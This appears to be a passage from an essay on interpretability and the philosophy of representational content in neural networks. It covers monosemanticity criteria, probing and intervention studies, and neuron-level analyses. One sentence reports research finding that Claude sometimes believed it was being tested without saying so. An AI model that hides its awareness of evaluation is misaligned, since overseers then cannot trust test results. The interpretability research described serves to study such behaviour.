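This resembles the difference measure and is just as permissive. We can apply a simplified version to R, with 1 minus the squared error as the score and a judge who knows how often R occurs with and without each state. The lift is 0.053 for "dog", 0.051 for "dog or fox", 0.003 for "fox" and 0.088 for the pattern on the retina. All four explanations score higher than the uninformative guess, and the retinal pattern again scores highest.

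Any score for monosemanticity still requires a decision about what counts as a concept. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence (2026)* lists three existing scores and proposes a fourth, because scores usually need either a list of labelled concepts or another model's judgement of which inputs are similar. Both rely on a partition that comes from outside the network.

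### Five meanings of "monosemantic"

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, distinguishes five criteria that researchers use to say that a unit has one meaning. Each resembles a repair that philosophers have proposed for probability-raising accounts, and has the same weakness as that repair.

| Criterion | Similar repair | Remaining difficulty |
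|---|---|---|
| The unit responds to a coherent set of inputs | Allow only natural kinds as contents | "Dog" and "dog-like thing" are both coherent |
| It reliably detects a concept | Set a threshold for probability | Weaker contents such as "dog or fox" pass too |
| It has a short description | Exclude contrived compounds | Length depends on the vocabulary |
| It plays a single causal role | Look at use | One role may fit several contents |
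| It can't be split further | Choose the most specific content | Splitting may have no natural end |

A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. A dictionary entry that responds to dogs but not to spaniels has a short, nearly correct description, but it doesn't reliably detect dogs. An entry learned from a network with random weights may respond to a coherent set of inputs without playing any useful causal role.

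How we measure reliability also matters, because a description can score highly on a balanced test even if the concept it describes usually occurs without the unit firing. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that written descriptions predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, in a comparison with random text. Suppose a description is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires, and the neuron fires in 1% of passages. Then the neuron fires in only about 16% of the passages that the description picks out.

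According to *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a unit is monosemantic if and only if it corresponds to a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation and splitting it further would not improve the explanation "at the chosen level of grain". The remaining criteria either provide inconclusive evidence of monosemanticity or describe units that people would find easy to understand.

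This is a sensible way to treat splitting, as long as the choice of grain isn't just a matter of taste. What the network does can help determine the grain. Dividing "dog" into breeds explains nothing more if later layers treat all breeds alike, but it does explain something if the network also has to name the breed, and then there may be separate vehicles for "dog" and "spaniel".

Even so, the two conditions show that a unit has one meaning without showing what it is. R could satisfy both, since its only effect is to make the animal run, but we still needed function to decide whether it meant "dog", "dog or fox" or the pattern.

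### What intervention adds to correlation

Chalmers observes that most theories of mental content rely on an information principle, a use principle, or both. Under the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those of evolution or training. Under the use principle, a state represents X when it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X. He thinks the information principle works well for perception and the use principle works better for abstract concepts such as democracy, though use often leaves the content indeterminate.

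Researchers rely on the information principle when they collect the inputs that activate an entry, and on the use principle when they change its activation and watch the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a case in which the two principles give different results. One neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 adds the name "John" to the model's output both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, even though it has a single effect on the output. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

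Chalmers's best example of intervention involves a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. They trained classifiers, or "probes", that could read the state of the board from the network's activations, such as whether a given square held a black tile. This shows only correlation, which, as Chalmers notes, is easy to find. They then changed the activations from the pattern for a black tile to the pattern for a white one, and the network made moves that suited a white tile. This rules out the possibility that the information was present but unused.

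Changing the pattern and observing the network's moves doesn't exclude every competing content. On Black's turn, a black tile is also a tile that belongs to the player about to move, so the change would affect the network's moves in the same way whether the pattern represented the tile's colour or its owner. To separate the two, researchers would have to make the same change on White's turn, when the two contents would lead to different moves.

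Interventions can also show that a state's content is narrower than it seemed. Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and its travel advice was then to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the model didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower, as we would expect if the edited state had meant that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Chalmers adds that such edits seem sensitive to words and not just to concepts, since the model handles "cheese" and "fromage" separately.

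Amplifying the Golden Gate entry shows that its direction affects what the model writes about. The result would be much the same whether the entry meant "the Golden Gate Bridge", "the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge" or "write about the Golden Gate Bridge". Amplification may also push the activation far beyond its normal range, so it shows what the network can do with the direction, not necessarily what it usually does.

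The choice between the bridge and text about the bridge is a distality problem. A language model's activations depend on the bridge only through the text and pictures it receives, so the input screens off the bridge, and most of the probabilistic rules favour the input. Function solved this problem for the animal because the dog, not the pattern, killed its ancestors. Function may help less with a language model, because initial training rewards the model for predicting the next word, and text about the bridge explains success at that task more directly than the bridge does. Later training may reward other things, such as giving correct directions to the bridge. Chalmers calls it tricky to say whether these models' states concern words or the world, but he thinks the models can represent at least the structure of the non-linguistic world.

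### Going back to neurons

Some researchers now doubt that we need a dictionary. Cammarata, who helped discover the neuron for cat faces and car fronts, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. He retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. He grants that this figure depends on how weak an activation we count and on what we treat as one thing.

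Tigges and colleagues respond to that dependence by describing a neuron's computational role, tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They found that removing the weakest 92.2% of one model's neuron activations increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowing the same increase in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. So even if each neuron has a clear role, a list of what a large model represents at one moment may be very long.

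Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has turned towards research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It did so partly because of a growing need to investigate unwanted behaviour by AI systems, and partly out of concern that models' written reasoning will reveal less of their thinking. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. These changes of priority don't show that networks have no determinate contents.

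Activations can also be translated into text without a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The descriptions helped them discover that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, which they confirmed by independent methods. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not the description is true. In the five-feature example, "features 2 and 5 are present" and "feature 1 is present at 0.62 of its usual strength" describe the same vector, so a perfect reconstruction can't show which description is right.
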